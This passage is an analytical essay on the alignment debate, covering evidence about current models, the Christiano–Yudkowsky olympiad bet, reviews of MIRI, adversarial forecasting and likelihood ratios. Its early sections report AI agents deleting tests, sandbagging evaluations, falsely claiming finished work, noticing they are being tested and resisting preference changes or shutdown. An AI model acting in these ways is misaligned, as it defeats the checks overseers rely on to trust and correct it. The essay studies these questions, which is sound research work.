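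One commenter agreed that Christiano was ahead but thought the gap was not huge, and recalled that Christiano had lost a bet with Yudkowsky about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another doubted that present models are coherent enough for their obedience to mean much, and expected them to become less obedient as they become more coherent.

A further objection is that steady progress in capability needn't produce steady warnings. Suppose the water behind a dam starts 50 centimetres below the top and rises by a centimetre a day. The town downstream stays dry for 50 days and floods on the 51st. A model might likewise pass every test until it is capable enough to fake them. Mowshowitz argues similarly in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the absence of a disaster only modestly offsets the underlying rise in risk.

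It would be a mistake to watch only how a model behaves when developers could also measure what it is able to hide. Tests such as LinuxArena try to measure this. They give the argument for small steps some support, and more than another year of good behaviour would. But a model that can underperform on purpose can make these tests underestimate what it could hide. Anthropic found no sign of deliberate underperformance in Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, although a model that was good at it would leave few signs.

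### Do models care about the world or only about their inputs?

The reassessment disputes a claim in *AGI Ruin* that bears directly on the second premise. Yudkowsky claims that nobody knows how to use rewards and sensory inputs to make a system care about particular things in the world. The system may come to care about its inputs instead, like the robot with the doorbell camera.

The reassessment's author found this irritating in the same way as the claim that a language model isn't intelligent because it only predicts the next word. The author imagined an AI building a Dyson sphere, a vast array of solar collectors around a star, while a sceptic asked whether it was just optimising its sensory data. A commenter replied that the example shows why the distinction matters, because a system that cared only about its inputs would find it easier to tamper with them than to build the sphere. A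 system that does build it must therefore care about something outside itself.

Another commenter thought the author had misread Yudkowsky. The commenter argued that we don't know whether a preference Claude expresses in conversation is about real events or about signals, and that no public technique gives us good reason to expect preferences about the real world, let alone about the particular things developers choose. The author agreed that the section attacked a straw man and planned to remove it.

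Suppose a coding agent has to repair a payroll program, and the developers will check its work with automatic tests. One agent might want the staff to be paid correctly, while another might want the tests to pass. Both will repair the program if that is the easiest way to get what they want, but only the second will delete the tests if that is easier. A participant in the discussion said that earlier models deleted tests more often than current ones do, and took this as evidence that developers can push models towards caring about actual outcomes rather than test results.

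It is evidence that they can change the behaviour. But if they penalise deleting tests, they might get an agent that wants the intact tests to show green, which is still a goal about appearances. The participant answered that we should expect this only if training has a systematic bias towards such goals, and saw no reason to believe it does. The other side pointed out that current models tend to seek apparent success, for instance by making unfinished work look finished. The record of Mythos 5.1 doesn't settle the matter for either side. The model is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task, but under pressure it is also more willing than recent models to assert things it knows are false.

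A better experiment would hide a fault in the payroll program that no visible test could catch, and see whether the agent reports it. An agent that cares about the staff's pay would report the fault, while one that cares only about passing tests would have no reason to. But a capable agent may report the fault because it suspects it is in an experiment. Anthropic found raised levels of awareness of being tested in Opus 5, though lower than in some other recent models, and tried to reduce the problem by using real code and realistic settings in its audits.

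Humans are evidence that a mind can come to care about the world in predictable ways. A child, for example, will probably grow fond of dogs and not of door hinges. But developers would need to be able to choose what a mind cares about, even if they wanted it to love door hinges, and nobody has shown how to do that.

The two sides of the 2026 exchange ended up closer than they had seemed. The commenter who defended Yudkowsky leaned towards expecting that a superintelligence would care about the world. The participant on the other side agreed that we don't know what current models want and can't reliably choose it. So the claim that trained systems will care only about their inputs looks weak, but the claim that developers can't reliably choose a system's goals still stands. The pessimists need only the second claim, because an AI that cares about the real world but wants something other than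 what its developers intended has a strong reason to rearrange it.

### Would the results carry over to another kind of AI?

All of this evidence comes from language models. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about future AI, argued in 2022 that the greatest danger will probably come from model-based reinforcement learning instead. In this approach, an agent learns how its world works and uses that knowledge to plan towards rewards. Byrnes thought such agents could think through problems and carry out their own ideas, somewhat as people do. He expected them to be much more capable and much less safe than language models trained mainly to predict text, so making language models safe would not make these agents safe.

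Byrnes also doubted that people would have long to practise on the new kind of system. He thought it might become able to destroy the world a couple of years after it began attracting a large share of researchers' attention, or even immediately, and he found a gap of ten years implausibly long. If he is right, a decade of gradual experience with language models would not substitute for experience with the new kind of system.

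The distinction Byrnes drew has since become less clear. Developers now train language models with a good deal of reinforcement learning and use them as agents that work for hours. But the training data still consists largely of human writing, which may explain much of the models' good behaviour. If developers are slowly turning language models into the kind of agent he described, the results apply to that kind of agent better than he expected, but his argument remains as strong if a different design overtakes language models.

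Results from today's models should count for less to the extent that dangerous AI may not resemble them. Suppose a run of good results would raise someone's confidence in prosaic alignment from 50% to 70% if dangerous AI will resemble today's models, and would leave it at 50% otherwise. If they give the resemblance a 60% chance, their overall confidence should rise to 62%. The same discount applies to bad results. A pessimist who dismisses good behaviour in language models because the dangerous systems will be different can't treat break-ins by language models as strong evidence about those systems.

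### Do both sides treat good and bad news alike?

Two Anthropic researchers have summed up the state of the field in quite different tones. Jan Leike wrote in January 2026 that alignment isn't solved but increasingly looks solvable. Evan Hubinger, who had left MIRI for Anthropic and was an internal reviewer of its 2025 pilot report, wrote in November 2025 that alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem. Hubinger thought most current models were fairly well aligned, but he expected the hard part to come with systems that people can no longer supervise directly. So the two may disagree less about how today's models behave than about how well current methods will work on those later systems.

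People on both sides sometimes judge good and bad news by different standards. The reassessment discounts the 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences, because the scenario was artificial. But much of the good news also comes from artificial scenarios, including Petri audits. It is hard to see why such tests should count as evidence that a model is safe but not that it is dangerous.

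Pessimists, by contrast, may be tempted to say that a model is too weak or too incoherent for its acceptance of correction to mean anything, but that the same model's lies about its work are an early sign of what is coming. Either reading could be right, but pessimists who hold both need to explain why weakness makes obedience uninformative and leaves dishonesty informative. One explanation is that a system that intends to deceive will behave well when it expects a check, but this doesn't apply to a model too incoherent to have a plan.

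It can be fair to update a lot on bad news and only a little on good news. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that the central difficulty is absent, and expects a 2026 model to behave well with probability 95% if the difficulty is absent and 80% if it is present. Good behaviour then raises their estimate to only about 54%, while a serious failure lowers it to 20%. These updates are consistent because the person expected good behaviour seven times out of eight, so the likely small rise and the unlikely large fall average out to zero. But someone who updates this way can't consistently claim to have expected frequent failures.

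Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* is an example of judging news against prior expectations. He calls some of the disclosures in Anthropic's August risk report alarming but considers the report a moderately positive update overall, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to admit to all of them.

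## How can researchers with opposed priors judge each other's results fairly?

People who disagree about alignment have tried to judge each other's work through expert review, long written debates, bets and joint forecasts. These attempts changed few minds, but they showed fairly precisely where the judging goes wrong, and a better procedure can build on those findings.

### A funder's review of MIRI

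In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy collected reviews of five MIRI papers on "highly reliable agent design". This part of agent foundations looks for complete, principled descriptions of how a system should reason and make decisions, and includes the work on logical uncertainty. The reviewers were seven computer science professors, one graduate student and the foundation's technical advisers. Some found individual papers novel and impressive, but the foundation concluded, very tentatively, that the research had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other technical work.

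Daniel Dewey, who led the foundation's work on technical safety, published his own assessment in 2017. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of reasoning were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, but he doubted that MIRI's theories would fit the systems people were likely to build. He gave MIRI's research about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI if it reached maturity and little other alignment work was done. He then halved this to 10% for a reason unrelated to MIRI's results. He expected that help to come from other research, mainly on training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve.

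Dewey also said that his estimate would be most likely to rise if he saw a case in which someone had used a complete formal description of a reasoner to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. He had found no such case. Serious trouble with the rival approach would make him more pessimistic about technical alignment work in general, but more optimistic that MIRI's part of it would help.

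Dewey's argument was weaker when he counted it against MIRI's research that few AI researchers championed it. He considered whether MIRI's unusual style and its position outside academia had put people off, but the reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately, and other MIRI topics, such as corrigibility, had attracted academic interest. He then gave a counterexample to his own argument. He was pretty sure that MIRI's decision theory was a very significant step forward in philosophy, yet few philosophers had taken it up. This suggests that good work can lack supporters, and Dewey admitted that he didn't know how many it would take to change his mind.

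One supporter seems to have influenced the foundation's decision later in 2017 to give MIRI its three-year, $3.75 million grant. One reason for the grant was a very positive review of the logical induction work by a machine learning researcher whom the foundation's advisers rated highly. The other was that the foundation had by then funded several other safety groups, so it worried less about seeming to endorse MIRI's approach above the rest. Only the first reason is evidence about the research, and since nobody had said beforehand how much one such review should count, it is hard to tell whether the foundation gave it too much weight or too little.

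The assessment also shows how hard it is to describe someone else's case. Dewey and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed argument for this research, but fell back on a simple one that relied on the danger of unforeseen problems. Soares called it a decent summary but said he would put less emphasis on unforeseen problems. MIRI had many foreseeable kinds of failure in mind, and expected a basic understanding of reasoning to help with a lot of them at once. Dewey answered that he had thought the case wasn't about particular failures.

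### Looking for something to bet on

In the autumn of 2021, Yudkowsky held a series of long written conversations with more hopeful researchers, and MIRI published the logs. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky spent a good part of September looking for a bet. Christiano expected AI to advance fairly smoothly until the end, and Yudkowsky expected abrupt jumps, but they had trouble finding an event they disagreed about because each thought his own view already fitted the present world. Yudkowsky imagined citing a trend as support for his view, only for Christiano to say he would happily bet on the same trend.

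Christiano and Yudkowsky did better when they named events that would count against one of their views. Christiano said it would count significantly against his if DeepMind, within a year, beat Google's other researchers at machine translation by a factor of ten in computing power. Yudkowsky said a $10 trillion training run would look much more like the world Christiano expected than the one he expected himself. Christiano also volunteered some evidence against his own view. He had been surprised that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, matched earlier translation systems with something like 10 to 100 times less computation.

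In November, Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to judge a result that had already appeared, and at first it went badly. A program called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system, had trained on 200 million frames. Yudkowsky wrote that this, if true, straight-up falsified Christiano's view as applied to modern AI. The apparent jump soon shrank as they discussed it, because MuZero had played better and an outside estimate put the real gain in efficiency at about fourfold. Christiano guessed that efficiency had risen fourfold in one of the previous two years and twofold in the other, so he didn't think another fourfold gain was unusual.

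The argument nevertheless went on for pages, until Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy asked why it hadn't stopped at that point. Yudkowsky agreed that it should have, and that a fourfold gain over two years did not challenge Christiano's view at all. After DeepMind published a similar method, Yudkowsky conceded that Christiano had won "a Bayes point". He partly blamed himself for forgetting that exciting news usually looks bigger at first than it is. If each man had written down how large a jump he expected, they could have settled the matter in a few minutes.

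### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did agree on one bet, and Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records the terms. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. A gold medal would double the odds of Yudkowsky's view relative to Christiano's, because Yudkowsky had thought it twice as likely. Four years without one would shift the odds toward Christiano's view by a factor of only about 1.1 (92/84).

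Christiano also wrote down in advance that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. He thought the bet would provide little evidence on deep facts about intelligence, or on whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had worked on automated theorem proving.

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six IMO problems and scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold (*OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*). Three former medallists had graded its proofs for the company. Google's system got the same score on the same five problems, but the contest's own coordinators graded its proofs (Willison 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Neither system solved the sixth problem, so these results did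 not count against Christiano's separate forecast that AI had only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem.

The terms of the bet left some room for argument. On *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market page about the bet, Christiano noted that the two bettors had sometimes said "by the end of 2025" and sometimes meant "before the 2025 contest". He also warned that he would be slower to accept a result if a developer took a long time to announce it, since the developer might have adjusted the system to the problems. He later confirmed that the market should pay out on "yes".

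The bet had a clear winner, but people still disagreed about what to learn from it. One commenter said that anyone paying attention would have seen the result coming, while another pointed out that the market had stood at about 40% shortly before the announcement. Others thought the 2025 problems were unusually easy. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* described OpenAI's claim to have used only general-purpose methods as the most impressive part. Someone in the original discussion had lost track of which underlying views the bet was supposed to distinguish.

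Someone who had trusted the two men equally about the pace of AI should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one at most. Christiano accepted that a smaller update would be reasonable, because neither of them had thought about the question very carefully. The result is almost no evidence about whether prosaic alignment will work, since a mathematics contest doesn't test whether a system pursues the goals its developers intended.

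A bet on how often surprises would occur might have suited Yudkowsky and Christiano better. Critics complained that Yudkowsky had mostly avoided making predictions. A defender replied that he claimed to know the eventual outcome but not the steps leading to it, and that he had offered to bet against any long list of confident predictions by Christiano. The critics thought this left only Christiano at risk of being proved wrong. But someone who expects surprises can also estimate how many of the predictions will fail.

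Suppose Christiano makes ten independent predictions and gives each a 90% chance, while somebody who expects a less orderly world gives each 70%. If nine come true, the evidence favours Christiano by 3.2 to one. If only seven do, it favours the other forecaster by 4.6 to one. This comparison works even if neither has a competing explanation for any of the ten events.

### Eight weeks of joint forecasting

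In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more structured experiment, described in its report *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven of the 22 participants were worried about AI, and the other eleven were sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Over eight weeks they exchanged arguments and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

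The worried participants' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. One of the best questions they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap by about one percentage point out of twenty.

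The participants mostly agreed about what would happen before 2030, so events before then can't do much to show who is right. Their continued disagreement therefore needn't mean they were stubborn. Their forecasts were also much closer over a longer period and a broader range of harms. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of the dispute was apparently about when such harms would occur. The study concerned AI risk as a whole, though, and researchers who disagree about one alignment method may find a test more easily.

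### Which experiments would both sides learn from?

During the public argument over Yudkowsky's pessimism in 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, predicted that a typical MIRI researcher would learn less than he would from almost any experimental result, and would consider nearly all experiments not worth the trouble. But he expected both sides to find a small number about equally informative, and a few to interest MIRI much more than him. He offered to bet on these predictions or to pick out candidate experiments.

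Yudkowsky gave some idea of where those few might be. He saw no use in testing whether larger models handle unfamiliar data better or worse than small ones, because he expected AGI to handle it well anyway and thought the danger was that alignment would hold up less well than capabilities. He was a little more interested in a project at Redwood Research, a safety laboratory that was training a language model to keep violence out of its stories, because researchers could look at what the model had actually learned instead of "nonviolence".

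Rob Bensinger of MIRI suspected that the dispute was about what researchers want to understand, rather than about experiments and theory. MIRI cares mostly about understanding what goes on inside a system, and most machine learning experiments only measure outputs. If he is right, a prosaic researcher who wants to persuade MIRI should choose an experiment that examines a model's internals, even if a behavioural test would be quicker and more convincing to colleagues.

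Some participants dismissed experiments because they could have predicted the results. One said they had been highly confident that when Ought, a research group, asked people to solve problems by splitting them into pieces, people would fail unless the way to split the problem was already obvious. Someone who expected a result has no reason to update on it. But results can easily seem obvious afterwards, so the claim should carry weight only if the person wrote the prediction down beforehand. Researchers could easily collect such predictions before each large experiment, and if the sceptics kept getting them right, that would be good evidence that the experiments were not worth running.

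### Is it correct, does it advance its own aim, and does the aim matter?

A reviewer who calls a result unimpressive may mean that it is wrong, that it is correct but does little for its framework's goal, or that it does a lot for a goal the reviewer considers unimportant. People with opposed priors can usually agree on whether a result is correct, and often on how much it advances its framework's goal, but they should expect to disagree about how important that goal is.

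Reviewers of MIRI's papers could find a theorem correct and even impressive, and still think it had little to do with the risks of AI. If the foundation had reported only the final verdict, MIRI's researchers couldn't have known whether to check their proofs, choose better problems, or argue harder for the relevance of the ones they had. Judging a result's correctness separately from its relevance also helps with the automated repairs of misbehaving models reported in 2026. A pessimist can accept that the repairs were real and served the prosaic aim of better-behaved models, and dispute only what they imply for much stronger systems.

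Another example from the 2021 argument concerns wireheading, in which a system interferes with its own reward signal. In 2018 Abram Demski described an easy version of the problem and its solution in about a sentence, then went on to harder ones. DeepMind later ran an experiment that one participant in the argument thought mostly confirmed what Demski had said. The participant saw some value in the experiment but thought Demski had made far more progress per hour of work. Someone could hold that view without doubting the experiment's result, and a laboratory that wants its methods tested on running systems could reasonably rank the experiment higher.

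It is harder to tell whether theoretical work has advanced its own aim, because there may be no experiment to examine. In an exchange reproduced in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, Ngo said he couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky's idea of consequentialism (roughly, planning by working back from a desired outcome) was a precise concept or an evocative metaphor. He compared it with the financier George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which can seem to explain almost anything once it has happened. Because he couldn't examine Yudkowsky's thinking directly, he asked for impressive predictions made in advance.

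Yudkowsky thought predictions were the wrong test of an abstraction. Newton's theory of gravity led astronomers to a new planet, but probability theory never led to a comparable discovery, and nobody thinks worse of it. Yudkowsky said one should ask how we know that a particular situation resembles the abstraction. He is right about mathematics, which needs only a proof. But the statement that future AI systems will resemble the abstraction is a claim about the world, so Ngo can reasonably ask for predictions about it, and they would help answer Yudkowsky's own question.

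### Agreeing on a likelihood ratio

Suppose Maya thinks there is a 20% chance that prosaic methods will suffice to align the first AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe, and Tom thinks there is a 90% chance. A laboratory plans to train a hidden goal into a model and then try to remove it with current methods. Another team will examine the model's internals to see whether the goal is gone or just no longer shows in its behavior. Maya and Tom agree beforehand that the experiment has a 60% chance of success if prosaic methods will suffice and a 20% chance if they won't. A success therefore has a likelihood ratio of three.

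If the experiment succeeds, both multiply their odds by three. Maya's go from 1 to 4 up to 3 to 4, which is a probability of 43%. Tom's go from 9 to 1 up to 27 to 1, or 96%. Maya has moved 23 percentage points and Tom only six, because he started closer to 100%, but they have treated the evidence in the same way. He would be wrong to complain that Maya is still below 50%, and she would be wrong to complain that he hardly reacted.

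If the experiment fails, the ratio is one half, because failure has a 40% chance if prosaic methods will suffice and an 80% chance if they won't. Maya falls from 20% to 11% and Tom from 90% to 82%, so the gap between them grows slightly, from 70 points to about 71. Even people who agree about what a result means shouldn't always expect it to bring them together. Three independent successes, however, would take Maya from 20% to 87%.

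Now suppose Maya rejects the ratio of three. She says results from a model this weak aren't evidence about the dangerous ones. In her view, the experiment has a 20% chance of success whether or not prosaic methods will suffice, so her ratio is one. If the experiment succeeds, she stays at 20% while Tom goes to 96%, and the gap widens to 76 points. Neither has made an arithmetic error, and repeating the experiment won't help.

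Maya gave success a likelihood ratio of one, which means failure also has a ratio of one, so Tom can object if she later cites a failed experiment as support. He can also ask her to name a result that would have a different ratio. Perhaps she would accept the same experiment on a model capable enough to detect that it was being tested. If no experiment anyone could run before the dangerous systems arrive would change her mind, then she and Tom disagree about whether evidence available by then can bear on the question, and they would do better to argue about that.

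Maya may also be less sure than she sounds. If she thinks there is an even chance that the experiment is informative, and that otherwise it is 40% likely to succeed in either case, the ratio is 5 to 3 and a success brings her estimate to 29%. People often treat evidence as either decisive or worthless when they believe its value is somewhere in between.

Tom could make the opposite mistake and set the ratio too high. It helps that they can also test their forecasts of the experiment itself. Given the agreed likelihoods, Maya should expect it to succeed with probability 28% and Tom with probability 56%. One experiment won't show who is better calibrated, but twenty might, long before anybody knows whether prosaic methods suffice. If about half succeed, Maya has reason to revise her prior or her likelihoods, and if a quarter succeed, Tom has reason to revise his.

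### What would happen without further research?

Maya and Tom may also find that they have been disagreeing about different things. To find out, they can use Ngo's idea of forecasting the risk with no further alignment research, and add forecasts for ten more years of work in each framework. With invented numbers, the answers might look like this:

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
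| With no further alignment research | 90% | 40% |
| With ten more years of prosaic work only | 75% | 8% |
| With ten more years of agent foundations only | 60% | 36% |

The first row shows that they disagree about how hard the problem is. The other rows show that they also disagree about techniques, since Maya thinks prosaic work would remove a sixth of the danger and Tom thinks it would remove four fifths. If Tom had given 90% in the first row and 18% in the second, they would have agreed about how hard the problem is and could have discussed only what prosaic methods can do.

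Forecasters have to agree on what counts as alignment research before they answer. Companies will train their products to follow instructions whatever anyone thinks about catastrophe, and a forecaster who counts that training as alignment research will give a higher figure for a world without alignment research. Nobody can score the first row afterwards, because people will go on doing the research, so the row can show where forecasters disagree but not who is right.

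### Finding the strongest version of a plan

Even a fair verdict is not much use if it judges a weak version of somebody's plan. In November 2021, Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, tried to avoid this by emailing his summary of a debate between Yudkowsky and Ngo to both of them before he published it. Shah and Yudkowsky then went through it almost line by line. Shah had presented one argument as Yudkowsky's main reason for pessimism, and Yudkowsky objected that he had only been answering Ngo's questions. Shah had also written that catastrophe would follow "unless" people found a way to constrain an AI's goals. Yudkowsky didn't want to rule out other solutions, and would say only that we should expect a catastrophe by default.

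Shah also asked how much Yudkowsky's overall view depended on the argument. Refuting it would make a big difference if it was central, but almost none if it was one of several independent reasons. Critics should probably ask this first, so they know whether a refutation is worth the effort.

A critic who doesn't check what the other side is trying to prove can waste a good objection. In the public discussion, a researcher at Anthropic who doubted that theorem-proving could make AGI safe offered $1,000 for a proof of how much a tiny change to one pixel could affect a program that reads handwritten digits. He suggested that if nobody could prove even that, nobody would prove anything useful about AGI. A theorist replied that he was attacking a straw man. She and others wanted a theory based on general assumptions about the world, which would yield mostly qualitative insights, and had no plans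 to prove theorems about particular sets of images. The researcher apologised and restated his objection. He said that theorems about AGI seemed absolutely necessary but nowhere near sufficient, and that proofs about simple models would not give reliable guarantees about large ones. This was a much better criticism, and it showed that the two disagreed less than it had seemed.

People with a plan need to make it specific enough for others to judge. Yudkowsky complained that optimists keep their descriptions so abstract that the AI they have in mind can change from one question to the next. He said they picture an AI that hands over designs for advanced nanotechnology when asked how powerful a helpful AI would be, but one that gives a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it would be. The complaint is fair when the two answers describe different systems, and optimists can address it by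 naming one task and answering both questions about it. The same applies to pessimists, who may picture a very weak overseer when they judge oversight and a very strong AI when they judge the danger.

It can also help to ask researchers how they expect their work to succeed. When Adam Shimi attacked MIRI's dismissal of prosaic work, one participant asked him how such work was supposed to lead to an aligned AGI. Shimi at first thought this was the wrong question, but later said the exchange had made him consider it seriously. Previously, he had asked only whether researchers were producing valuable knowledge. He also apologised for stating his impressions of MIRI as if they were facts.

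### Belief and funding are separate decisions

Even if Maya and Tom agreed on every probability, that wouldn't mean all the money should go to the likelier approach. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made this point about science in general in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). A community can do better by keeping some people on an approach that everyone thinks is probably wrong, because the hundredth person working on the favourite adds very little.

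Suppose a field has 100 researchers and two approaches, exactly one of which is right. Everyone gives A an 80% chance of being right and B a 20% chance. If an approach is right, n people working on it succeed with probability n/(n + 10), so ten people have a 50% chance and ninety have a 90% chance. If all 100 work on A, the field succeeds with probability 73%. If 30 of them work on B instead, the probability rises to 85%, the highest possible. This split is best even though everyone thinks B is probably wrong. If everyone gave B only a 10% chance, it would still be best for 20 people to work on it.

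Researchers who each choose the approach most likely to be right would all choose A. Kitcher argued that less noble motives can improve the field's chance of success. If people want credit for solving the problem, some will prefer B, where they would share the credit with fewer colleagues. In this example, 14 people would end up on B, and the field's chance of success would be 83%. Kitcher's argument may not apply to alignment, where someone who joins an unpopular framework may struggle to get paid.

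In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Kevin Zollman studied how a field can give up on a good idea too early. His main example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, most researchers dropped the idea. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize for it. In Zollman's model, scientists choose between two methods, see each other's results, and switch to whichever looks better. If they all see every result at once, a few unlucky results can make them all abandon the better method, leaving nobody to produce results that would correct the mistake.

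Zollman found that a field can protect itself if its members share less information, or if they start with strong opinions that take a lot of evidence to change. If they do both, they disagree for too long. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is difficult to learn about, for instance because the two methods are nearly equally good or results are scarce. Alignment may well be such a problem, but its researchers already have plenty of strong opinions, so they don't need to stop reading each other's work. Maya's obstinacy may be useful to the field if it keeps her working on agent foundations while Tom's colleagues do something else.

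Dewey similarly separated his beliefs from his funding decisions. His 10% estimate was low, and he thought that money for MIRI would do less than other safety grants to bring AI researchers into the field. But he was keen to support at least some of this work because hardly anyone else would pay for it if his foundation didn't. He wanted enough of it to continue for other researchers to come across it, and for people to find out if it mattered more than it seemed to. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for this.

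In Zollman's model, every attempt with the unpopular method yields some evidence about whether it works. But a small theoretical programme might produce correct theorems for twenty years without anyone learning whether they apply to real systems. A funder who wants to maintain such a programme as a hedge should therefore ask its researchers to spend part of their effort testing whether the theorems apply. Dewey's own test, using a complete formal theory to explain or fix one fault in an existing AI system, would be enough.
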